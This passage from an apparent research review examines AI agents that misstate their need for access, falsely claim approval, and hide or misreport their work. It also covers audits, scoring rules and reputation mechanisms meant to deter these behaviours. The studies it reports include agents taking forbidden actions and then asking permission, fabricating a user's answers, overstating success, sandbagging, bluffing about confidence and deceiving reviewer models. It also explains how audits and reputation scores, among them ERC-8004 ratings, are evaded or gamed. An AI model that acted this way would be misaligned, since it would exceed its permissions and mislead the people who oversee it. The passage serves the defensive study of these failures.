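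This study still doesn't test access requests, because the agents made the statements to customers, who had no power to approve a change. The contrast with permitted changes comes partly from the study's design, since an agent that makes a permitted change can give a true reason. The study also used old models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini).

The counts also do not prove deception, since an agent that had misread the booking date would say the same thing in good faith. A further experiment makes error more plausible. The researchers gave three other models the records of 99 cases up to the point of a forbidden change and let them choose the next step. Gpt-oss made the change in 40 per cent of cases, Gemma 4 did so in 15 per cent, and Qwen3.8 in 6 per cent. The researchers then added a question about whether the policy allowed the change, with the truthful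 answer that it did not, and only one of the 297 attempts went ahead. These models mostly broke the rule because they did not know it applied, though the four original models may have behaved differently.

### False claims about approval

Fayyazi and colleagues found clearer signs of deception in CAPE-Bench, their own benchmark. It has 24 kinds of task, such as exporting data or giving someone access, all with simulated tools. Each task has two versions that differ in a single fact, which determines whether the key action is allowed. The researchers tested four models small enough to run and inspect themselves. After reading that the action was forbidden, the agents took it anyway in 2 to 13 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

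Some agents then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the approver refused, they reported that they had been unable to complete the action. In the sales report example, the assistant would read the refunds table, ask finance for access, be refused and tell the user that it never saw the data. Finance would see only a routine request, and the database's log would be the only record that the assistant had read the table before asking.

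Among 1,081 cases in which an agent knowingly took a forbidden action, the final report was false 70 per cent of the time if the agent had asked for permission afterwards, and 8 per cent of the time if it had not. Much of this gap comes from one model, Muse Glimmer, which often asked afterwards and gave false reports about 70 per cent of the time whether or not it had asked. After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, false reports were 2.8 times as likely when an agent had asked afterwards. Forgetfulness does not explain these reports well. When the researchers inserted an accurate log of the agent's actions just before it wrote its report, the share of false reports in such cases fell only from 80 to 71 per cent.

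In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a model to grade 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and from its own use. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their code, and others added code to a project's main version without authorisation.

In one session, the agent had to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. Each time, the agent assumed the user had made a specific choice and recorded it as the user's decision. The user later asked where the answers had come from. Because an empty reply gave the agent no basis for any answer, Transluce treats the record as fabricated, whatever the agent may have believed.

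Transluce found severe cases of agents overstating success in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions, and of agents weakening review without the user's permission in 1.9 per cent. Both categories cover much more than false claims of approval, so neither figure measures how often agents make such claims.

### False accounts of finished work

Larger studies have measured whether agents report their work honestly, but they do not cover requests for access. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete, for example because the tool for reading a file was broken. When the file tool was broken, Kimi K2 did not mention the problem in 97.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1, the most honest model on that task, did not mention it in 27.5 per cent. Some agents created the missing file and treated it as the real one.

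Guo and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it claims more success than the agent achieved, so their figures can include honest mistakes. Agents concealed failures more often when they had to answer in a strict format, such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to explain that something went wrong.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates deception from error more carefully by giving the agent the relevant facts and checking whether its statements or actions misrepresent them. The benchmark contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflicting goal. The table shows how often four of the nine models deceived with and without the added condition.

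| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Long tasks with changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

Another model judged the results, and its verdicts matched those of human volunteers in 97 per cent of a sample of 100. The increases suggest that a low rate of dishonesty in calm conditions is a poor guide to behaviour under pressure. An agent that lacks a permission it needs to finish its task faces a similar conflict between success and honesty. It may therefore be more likely to misstate its need, although DecepEval does not test this.

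### The effect of a false reason on a reviewer

False reasons can be effective even if they turn out to be rare. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent sought another's approval for a proposal that the rules gave grounds to reject. The proposals concerned code with a security flaw, a scientific report that departed from its registered plan, and the use of personal data. The reviewing agent could consult the relevant documents before deciding.

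Telling the requesting agent to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points. In runs where it attempted deception and followed its other instructions, the increase was about 36 points. Persuasion without false claims raised approval by 18 to 19 points. Part of each increase comes from the test design, because agents told to influence the reviewer could keep trying after a refusal, while in the comparison runs the reviewer's first decision was final. The study shows how vulnerable reviewers are, but it doesn't measure how often agents would lie unprompted, because these agents were told to deceive.

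### Which safeguards each behaviour defeats

An agent can gain access by giving a false reason if the decision relies on that reason, whether it is made by a person, a reviewer model or a fixed rule that treats the agent's stated purpose as fact. Hiding the agent's explanation from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, prevents this but also removes some useful context. A claim of approval is easier to check because software can look for the approval in a record that the agent cannot edit. Vuppala recommends a design in which a separate service grants access only after reading the approved details from such a record. An agent cannot make a sensitive call first and request permission afterwards if a checkpoint holds every such call until someone has answered the request.

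An approver that can judge a task's needs only from the agent's request can't tell when the request is inflated. Finance may accept that the report requires refund data without knowing that one table would be enough. A narrow, short-lived grant limits the harm from such a mistake, whereas a reusable approval carries the excess access into later tasks.

An agent with broad permissions can go beyond its assignment without submitting a request, so even a perfect reviewer of honest requests would not catch it. The remedy is to compare every call with the agent's current assignment as well as the account's permissions. Kanchi tested two such safeguards on the incident queue, a fixed rule and a reviewer model that received the list of assignments. Both stopped every attempt to change the other agent's incident. Without them, the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet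 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With either safeguard, this fell to at most one.

Neither safeguard stopped an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident, because its assignment allowed it to set that value. To catch this, the system would need to get the correct severity from a source other than the agent.

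## Can honest requests be made the agent's best choice?

When an agent's claim cannot be checked against another source, as with the severity of its own incident, designers can try to make false claims earn the agent less reward than honest ones. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing rules under which self-interested parties still do what the designer wants. It assumes that the agent's behaviour tends towards whatever earns the most reward. This does not require any intent to deceive, since training that rewards finished tasks may be enough to favour whatever wording gets requests approved.

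Suppose finance would refuse the report assistant's honest request for the whole finance database but grant one that exaggerated the need. Access is worth 1 to the assistant. If asking is free and nobody checks afterwards, the assistant gets 0 from the honest request and 1 from the exaggerated one. Prices, budgets and audits are meant to change these payoffs.

### Prices and budgets

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose giving agents a budget for extra access. An agent starts with few permissions and can temporarily acquire more, within limits its owner sets. Each addition uses up part of the budget, which refills over time. The amount used rises with the power of the permission, with its closeness to a mandatory safety limit and with repeated requests. The agent can see these amounts while planning, so it can choose a plan that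 uses less of the budget or give back access it no longer needs.

For example, the assistant might have 10 points a day and use 2 for the refunds table or 6 for the whole database. If it expects to need other data later, it has a reason to choose the table. That reason disappears late in the day if unused points expire.

Charging points for access discourages requests that are of little value to the agent, but it doesn't show whether the task needs the access. The assistant will still request the database whenever the convenience is worth the extra 4 points, and an attacker who has hijacked it would spend the whole budget on one theft. The budget more dependably caps how much access an agent can accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues describe a concept and leave open how well it works in practice.

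### Audits and penalties

An audit checks some claims after the fact and penalises false ones. Let G be the gain from a false claim, p the chance that the system catches it, and L the penalty. If the agent keeps its gain even when caught, lying does not pay when

G − pL < 0, that is, L > G/p.

With a gain of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 1/0.05 = 20. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a version for language models in which the agent loses the gain when caught. If a true and a false report take equal effort to prepare, the condition becomes

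(1 − p)G − pL < 0, that is, L > G(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed, gain kept | Penalty must exceed, gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

The first column is the chance that an audit both happens and detects the falsehood. If finance audits 5 per cent of requests and recognises only half of the false ones it audits, the chance is 2.5 per cent and the penalty must exceed 40. Taking back the gain makes little difference when audits are rare, and the gain from access to data often can't be taken back.

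In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product. Rare audits with heavy penalties can therefore deter as effectively as frequent audits with light ones. Frequent audits cost more to run, but rare audits with heavy penalties concentrate the harm of any mistake on a few agents. Suppose auditors wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest requests they audit. With a 5 per cent audit rate and a penalty of 20, every honest request carries an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.1, so an agent would stop making honest requests worth less than that.

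*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who sets a separate audit rate for each kind of report and must spend resources on every audit. Finance could likewise audit requests for the database more often than requests for one table, because an agent gains more from a false claim when it is asking for the database.

But tying audits to what the agent discloses can give it a reason to conceal things. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines models' reports of which factors influenced their answers. In 600 simulated cases, when the audit rate was proportional to what the model reported, concealment was the best choice in 26 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring rule. When the audit rate did not depend on the report, honest reporting was best in every case. With a minimum audit rate of 10 per cent for all reports, it was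 best in 98.4 per cent of cases. If finance audited only requests that mention staff comments, assistants would have a reason not to mention them.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

Some requests rest on a forecast that no single audit can check. For example, the assistant might put its chance of completing the task safely at 60 per cent, which is consistent with both success and failure. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that the assistant gets the highest reward, on average, by reporting its true belief.

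The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast. If the agent reports r and the outcome o is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is (r − o)², and lower is better. When the true chance of success is p, the expected score is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent cannot influence the second term, so its best report is r = p. With a true chance of 0.6, the two reports compare as follows:

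- Reporting 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- Reporting 0.7 gives 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25.

Overstating therefore costs 0.01. Now suppose finance approves only requests with a reported chance of at least 0.7. The honest agent is refused, while the one that reports 0.7 pays 0.01 and gets the access. Any approval worth more than 0.01 on the same scale pays for the lie. In general, for an approval worth v and a threshold t above p, overstating pays when

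v > (t − p)².

The table applies this to an approval worth 0.04.

| True chance | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Most profitable report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.0001 | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.4, the truth |

Giving the Brier score more weight increases the penalty for each lie, but an agent just below the threshold can still cross it with almost no penalty. Replacing the threshold with a gradual rule doesn't help either. If finance approved each request with a probability equal to the reported chance, every agent would do best to overstate its true figure by 0.02, and finance would still approve many risky requests.

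*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that finance can sometimes make the right decisions anyway by raising the threshold by √v, where v is what approval is worth to the agent. In the example, the threshold rises to 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. Agents with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.9 now report 0.9, while agents below 0.7 would lose more by exaggerating than the approval is worth. Finance approves exactly the requests it wants to approve, although many of the reported figures are false. This requires finance to know v, and v must be the same for every task. In the example, the method fails if v is more than 0.09, because the threshold would have to exceed 1.

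### Three goals that conflict

Lovén and colleagues derive a more general result from this problem. An agent cannot fully achieve all three of these goals at once:

- **Helpfulness.** It chooses the most useful action.
- **Calibration.** Each reported chance equals the true chance of success.
- **Autonomy.** It always gets approval to act without a person's help.

To prove this, suppose the most useful action has a 0.6 chance of success and approval requires 0.7. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated proposes that action and reports 0.6, so finance refuses. To get approval, the agent has to exaggerate the chance or choose a safer but less useful action, such as reporting gross sales.

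The result assumes that the agent knows its true chance and the approver does not, and that some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold. It rules out only achieving all three goals perfectly, so an agent might still come close. The incentive to exaggerate also requires that approval be worth something to the agent.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of calibration. Suppose half the assistant's tasks have a 0.9 chance of success and half have 0.6. If it reports 0.75 every time, its reports always clear the threshold. They also pass a common test of calibration, which compares reported chances with success rates, because 0.75 is the assistant's overall success rate. But finance can't use the reports to tell which requests are more likely to succeed.

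Detecting exaggeration from outcomes takes many observations. By the bound Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 outcomes are enough to distinguish a true rate of 0.6 from a claimed 0.7 with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so halving the exaggeration quadruples it. A record of 10 or 50 outcomes, as in the access tiers described earlier, would often be too short to reveal such exaggeration.

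Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote up to 32 answers to each question. A program then selected the answer with the best total score, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for clearing the threshold. The confidence in each answer came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

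Without the bonus, choosing from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. A bonus with four times the weight of the Brier score made that score 41 per cent worse than with no bonus. With a bonus and a threshold of 0.7, 65.8 per cent of the selected answers to questions the model could not answer reliably had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6 per cent without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

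Because the program made these choices and knew the correct answers, the experiment shows what a training process with the same scoring would reinforce, not that a deployed model would exaggerate. Lovén and colleagues also interpret their theory as describing an incentive that acts through training, without the model having to work out that exaggerating is to its advantage.

They propose two solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. In the first, an outside mechanism forces the agent to hand any task below the threshold to a competent person or system. In the second, a separate critic estimates the chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy. The critic has no reason to exaggerate because it gains nothing from approval, but it needs the same information about the task as the agent. For similar reasons, OpenAI separates the agent that works from the agent that approves, though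 its reviewer judges whether an action should run and does not report a probability.

### When a user should believe a confident agent

Repeated dealings might keep an agent honest, since a false claim could reduce trust in it later. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with a user and an agent over two rounds. In each round, the agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then does the task herself or pays the agent a fee to do it. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she observes its performance only if she delegates. Finance likewise learns how the assistant handles the refunds table only after granting access.

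The model distinguishes three main situations in the final round:

- **Conditional trust.** The user delegates only after a high report. Strategic agents, meaning those that report whatever pays best, then always report high, but enough high reports still come from easy tasks to make delegation worthwhile.
- **Blind trust.** The user delegates whatever the report says. This can happen when she has a very high opinion of the agent's ability but doubts its honesty, so that even a low report may come from an easy task.
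- **Distrust.** The user never delegates, because too many high reports would be bluffs.

Suppose the agent succeeds at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, and delegation is worthwhile above 70 per cent. Let a be the expected share of easy tasks and h the chance that the agent is honest. A high report is worth acting on when

a / ((1 − h)(1 − a)) ≥ (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 2.

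The left side compares high reports from easy tasks with bluffs about hard ones.

| Expected share of easy tasks | Chance of honesty needed to act on a high report |
|---|---|
| 25% | At least 83% |
| 50% | At least 50% |
| 67% or more | Any |

A capable agent can therefore be worth using even if it always claims to be confident. The user is then relying on the agent's ability, and its stated confidence gives them no information.

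Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting cannot be a stable outcome of this game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck. Bluffing would not reduce her trust, so a strategic agent would bluff. Reputation limits bluffing only when the user is already suspicious. Even then, an agent whose reputation would survive one failure bluffs on every hard task, while one that would lose her trust after a single failure may bluff only some of the time if it values the next fee enough.

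The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and time preferences, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of hard tasks and 98 per cent of easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was always to bluff, it bluffed in 72 per cent of cases, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

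The same incentive distorted the model's reports of how likely its answers to real mathematics questions were to be right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2 per cent and its accuracy 72.6 per cent. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Answers with a reported confidence of 90 per cent or more were correct 86.8 per cent of the time outside the game and 74.0 per cent inside it.

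The researchers calculate that a user who trusted the model in the first experiment would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent bluffed, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, because an easy task and a bluff produce the same report. These figures come from one model and a simulated user who follows a formula. The agent also earned its fee whatever the outcome, so a contract that paid only for success would change the incentives.

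### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

Claims about ability are easier to check than claims about need, because an agent that cannot write a correct database query cannot pass a test that requires one. A capable agent can still fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases a theory on this asymmetry. The designer knows neither what the agent can do nor what it prefers, so the rules have to give the agent reasons both to report honestly and to follow instructions afterwards. Otherwise, an agent might combine two deviations, such as understating its ability in order to get certain permissions and then misusing them.

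In one of their examples, the designer tests an agent and then decides which actions to permit. The best action depends on circumstances that only the agent observes. The agent may prefer actions some distance from the ones the designer wants, and this distance is its bias. The value of testing depends on how ability and bias go together:

- **More capable agents are less biased.** The designer can do as well as if she knew each agent's ability and bias. She gives wider permissions to agents that pass harder tests, and the weaker, more biased agents cannot pass them.
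- **More capable agents are more biased.** Testing does not help, and the best choice is one fixed set of permissions for all. If weaker agents got more freedom because they were less biased, a stronger agent could fail the test to get the same freedom.

Finance therefore needs some reason to believe that more capable assistants are also better behaved before it rewards high test scores with more access. The test would have to measure an ability relevant to safe use, such as calculating refund totals without copying staff comments. A claim that the report needs the refunds table differs from a test score because an agent can make the claim whether or not it is true.

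Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weaker AI system, such as a reviewer model, that monitors a stronger one and sets its permissions. In their theoretical model, a carefully chosen menu of rewards can lead the stronger system to take the best action, even if the monitor is biased in a way the designer does not know. But the monitor has to observe the stronger system's bias, for example by reading its reasoning, and the rewards have to matter to both systems. The paper is a preliminary draft with deliberately simple examples, so it shows what is possible under these assumptions, not how current agents behave.

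### Do language models respond to penalties?

The theory requires agents to adjust when dishonesty lowers their expected payoff. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* found that whether language models did this in experiments depended on how clearly the payoffs were presented. When a table listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff, whether it was truthful or concealed something. When they had to work out the best report from a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful one much less often, even under the rule that rewarded truth.

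*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty that agents had to experience. Four language models acted as sellers in a simulated market based on real product catalogues and wrote their own listings. They were told to be honest, but 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. The market operator could not check the products and received only complaints, some of them mistaken.

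The researchers' penalty lowers a seller's reputation, and so its sales, according to the formula

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its reputation from 0 to 1, and c is the general severity. The tolerance τ, about 0.075 here, allows for the complaints that even an honest seller receives. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation, on the assumption that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely.

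Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a constant penalty and 96 per cent under the beta reputation formula, because neither of those makes allowance for mistaken complaints. The rule also protected buyers better than the alternatives the researchers tested with all four models. It did so partly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, which protects buyers even if those sellers do not change their behaviour.

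The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when software added a short note after each fall in reputation, asking the seller what might have caused it without mentioning honesty. With a memory that kept the lesson for later rounds, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models (Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B) and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. A general note at the same moments had almost no effect. Without the memory, sellers went back to false claims once their reputation recovered.

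Explaining the penalty in the instructions worked less well. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were correcting themselves, but about half the features they added were still false. These are all older models, and newer ones may connect a loss with its cause without help. The results so far suggest that a designer cannot assume a penalty will change a model's behaviour just because it would change a perfectly rational agent's.

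### Who bears the penalty?

In the market experiment, the penalty for dishonesty was lost simulated sales. A deployed assistant has no money of its own, so a penalty has to affect someone or something that can change the assistant's behaviour.

The operator bears a fine or a lost deposit, and can respond by retraining the model, replacing it or supervising it more closely. But if an outsider planted the instruction behind the false request, the penalty still falls on the operator instead of the outsider. A deposit also limits how large the penalty can be. If the most an operator can lose is 4 times the gain from a false request, the audit inequality requires at least a 25 per cent chance of detection.

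Penalising false requests during training can change the model itself, but only if the trainers can recognise them. Once the model is in use, a lower reputation score affects its next request only if the model receives that information or its permissions change.

Reducing the assistant's access is easier, because the system controls that access directly. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory of Bergemann and colleagues to repeated interactions, where the prospect of future permissions can reward honesty now. This gives the assistant an incentive only if its training or memory makes future access affect its current choices. Otherwise, losing access still limits what the assistant can do next, but the user may be the one harmed when the sales report is late.

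### Deciding without the agent's word

Security engineers can reply that a system should not depend on honest requests. Finance can read the user's original message to see whether she asked for net sales. Software can check whether the approved records already contain the refund figures and whether the policy lets this user see them. If all three checks support the request, finance can issue a short-lived token for that one table. The assistant's claim that the table is "essential" doesn't affect the decision, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

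This approach also works when the agent does not respond to incentives. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential the system never issued, however sophisticated its reasoning, so the protection should hold as agents become more capable. A penalty, by contrast, has to keep pace with an agent's ability to avoid detection.

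Finance can still use the assistant's message to see which table to look at and which facts to check, without treating it as evidence that those facts are true.

The reply is strongest for identity, past approvals and the contents of a record, because a system can look these up. It is weaker for a need that emerges during the task. The permission-scoping study computes an agent's permissions from the task description when the work is assigned, but the sales report's description didn't mention refunds. Software may confirm that the approved records lack refund figures but be unable to judge whether gross sales would satisfy the user. Finance can ask her, but that would interrupt her.

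Some warnings may also come only from the agent, for example that it is unsure how to separate the staff comments from the refund figures. If every such admission leads to a refusal, the agent again does better by staying silent, as it did under the approval threshold. Finance could instead remove the comments before releasing the table, so that the assistant can admit its doubts and still finish the report.

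## How are reputations gamed, and what limits the damage?

If finance relies on the report assistant's record instead of its word, the assistant's operator can manufacture a good record or discard a bad one. There are four common ways to game a reputation:

- **False identities.** The operator creates many identities that praise the assistant, which is a Sybil attack.
- **A new name.** After bad ratings, the operator registers the assistant again with a clean record.
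- **Laundering.** The assistant mixes enough good conduct with the bad to keep a passable score.
- **Betrayal after small tasks.** The assistant earns a high score on work of little value, then cheats when much more is at stake.

### Suspect reviewers on three blockchains

The most detailed evidence on false identities comes from ERC-8004, the public registry of agents. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also collected the transaction fees, related payments and the files that the entries link to.

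| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspect reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
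| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues identified suspects by tracing the source of each reviewer's first deposit. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, and another account usually supplies it. The researchers followed these deposits back through earlier accounts and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source, even across blockchains. They did not count smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as sources, because these can serve many unrelated users.

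Accounts that received their first deposits from the same source are not necessarily coordinated, since an exchange may fund many unrelated customers. Checking for a shared source may also miss some groups. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. Only one of the accounts made any further transactions.

The reviewers' behaviour often supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of that blockchain's total. Of these ratings, 73.2 per cent were exactly 70.

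Suspect ratings raised some scores and lowered others. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspect ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. On Ethereum, the suspect ratings were concentrated on agents that listed a service, the ones customers are most likely to choose. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

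### What a false rating buys

An owner can get around ERC-8004's ban on self-rating by funding a new account and submitting the rating from it, which costs only the transaction fee.

Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, on a scale that ends at 100. To raise the average to a target τ, the owner needs

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 therefore needs 4 × 10/10 = 4 false ratings to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one. On Base, agents with payments that the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of that one rating.

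The registry makes manipulation even easier because it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Using the median instead of the average would keep a single extreme rating from distorting an agent's score. It would not correct the score of an agent whose ratings are mostly false, which is probably common on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Requiring proof of payment helps only if someone checks the proof. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6 per cent of them were from suspect reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Even if the payment is real, the operator may have paid itself.

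Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder, and requiring a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after losing a dispute. An operator could get around the limit on influence by funding its accounts from separate sources, though this would take more effort.

### Which scores can resist false identities?

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, showed that false identities can game a broad class of reputation functions, not just badly designed averages. They represent ratings as a network in which each link shows how much one participant trusts another. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are. No symmetric function can resist false identities unless it gives everyone the same score.

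An attacker can copy the whole network by creating one false identity for every participant and reproducing all the links among them. The copy of the best-rated agent then has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric reputation function must give both the same score.

An asymmetric function avoids this by starting from someone the evaluator already trusts. One example is maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe of limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the evaluator to an agent. Suppose finance trusts a partner company up to 10 units, and the partner trusts a shop's agent up to 4. The shop's agent then scores 4, even if it creates a thousand identities that praise it, because all of finance's trust still has to pass through the partner's link to it.

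This protects each identity's score, but not necessarily finance's money. The shop's agent can extend trust to its false identities so that each also scores 4. If finance risked 4 units on every identity, its total loss would grow with the number of identities. Finance therefore also has to record how much of the partner's link it has already used.

### Starting again under a new name

Under the beta formula, an agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 3/12 = 0.25, while a newcomer scores 0.5. The agent can therefore double its score by changing its name. Under the access tiers described earlier, this would restore its access to the approved sales records.

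AgentCap's rule creates an even stronger incentive to register a new identity, because doing so would immediately restore a score that otherwise takes 79 normal outcomes to recover. The rule is safe only if the organisation controls who can register an agent.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can easily get a new name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from participants with established reputations. A cheat who changes names then has to go through that treatment again.

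Suppose an established agent earns 5 units per task, but a newcomer earns only 1 for each of its first n tasks. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name therefore forgoes 4n units. If cheating gains 30 units, this probationary period must last at least eight tasks to make cheating unprofitable. Every honest newcomer then also forgoes 32 units, because nobody can tell honest newcomers from returning cheats.

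Friedman and Resnick model a large number of players who meet at random, take part for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no stable arrangement in this model can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers are treated poorly until they build a good reputation. An open registry where agents can easily change their names therefore cannot fully welcome newcomers and also deter cheats through reputation alone.

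*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, covers the alternatives of charging for names and having participants commit to one. A charge keeps out honest newcomers who expect to earn less than the fee. A commitment could stop participants from starting afresh under a new name, without a probation period, but only if each operator can get only one such name. Somebody would probably have to verify the operators, which would make registries such as ERC-8004 less open than intended.

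### Mixing good conduct with bad

An agent that keeps its name can try to offset bad conduct with good. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) examines this problem in systems where agents report one another for breaking rules. The score in that paper measures how reliable an agent's reports are, not how safely the agent uses access. But its formula is similar to the beta formula, so the score's weaknesses are also relevant to access scores.

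The researchers built three simulations in which agents competed for social media users, chatbot customers or fish in a shared lake. Half the agents were bad because the researchers had either trained them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or told them to win at all costs. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent. The agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports against competitors in the social media and chatbot simulations, although their training had not covered reporting. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

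In a more careful version, a small model checks reports, and each agent has a score based on the results:

score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty).

Here v is the number of reports the check confirmed, and f is the number it rejected. A new agent scores 2/3. A report from an agent that scores at least 2/3 triggers a check on its own, while a report from a lower-scoring agent needs support from other reports.

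Ye and Steinhardt compare three penalties, with p as the long-run share of false reports:

- **Symmetric: f.** The score settles at 1 − p. An agent can make almost a third of its reports false and stay above 2/3 indefinitely.
- **Fixed but heavier: 3f.** The score settles at (1 − p)/(1 + 2p). For an even mix of true and false reports, this is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Continuing to file false reports at the same rate then does no further harm to the score. An agent can still stay above 2/3 if fewer than one in seven of its reports are false.
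- **Escalating: 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on.** The total is 3f(f + 1)/2. This grows with the square of f, while the credit for true reports grows only in proportion to their number, so any steady mix eventually brings the score close to zero.

The table applies the three formulas to an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| Reports filed | Symmetric | Fixed weight of 3 | Escalating |
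|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

An agent can still build up credit with true reports before filing false ones. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones under the symmetric penalty without falling below 2/3. The fixed penalty reduces this to 42 and the escalating one to 9.

Escalation also punishes honest mistakes, because the formula counts them permanently. A reporter that is wrong once in every 20 reports would drop below 2/3 with its sixth mistake, after 120 reports. An access system that used such a rule would need some way to discount old errors, but this would also give cheats another chance.

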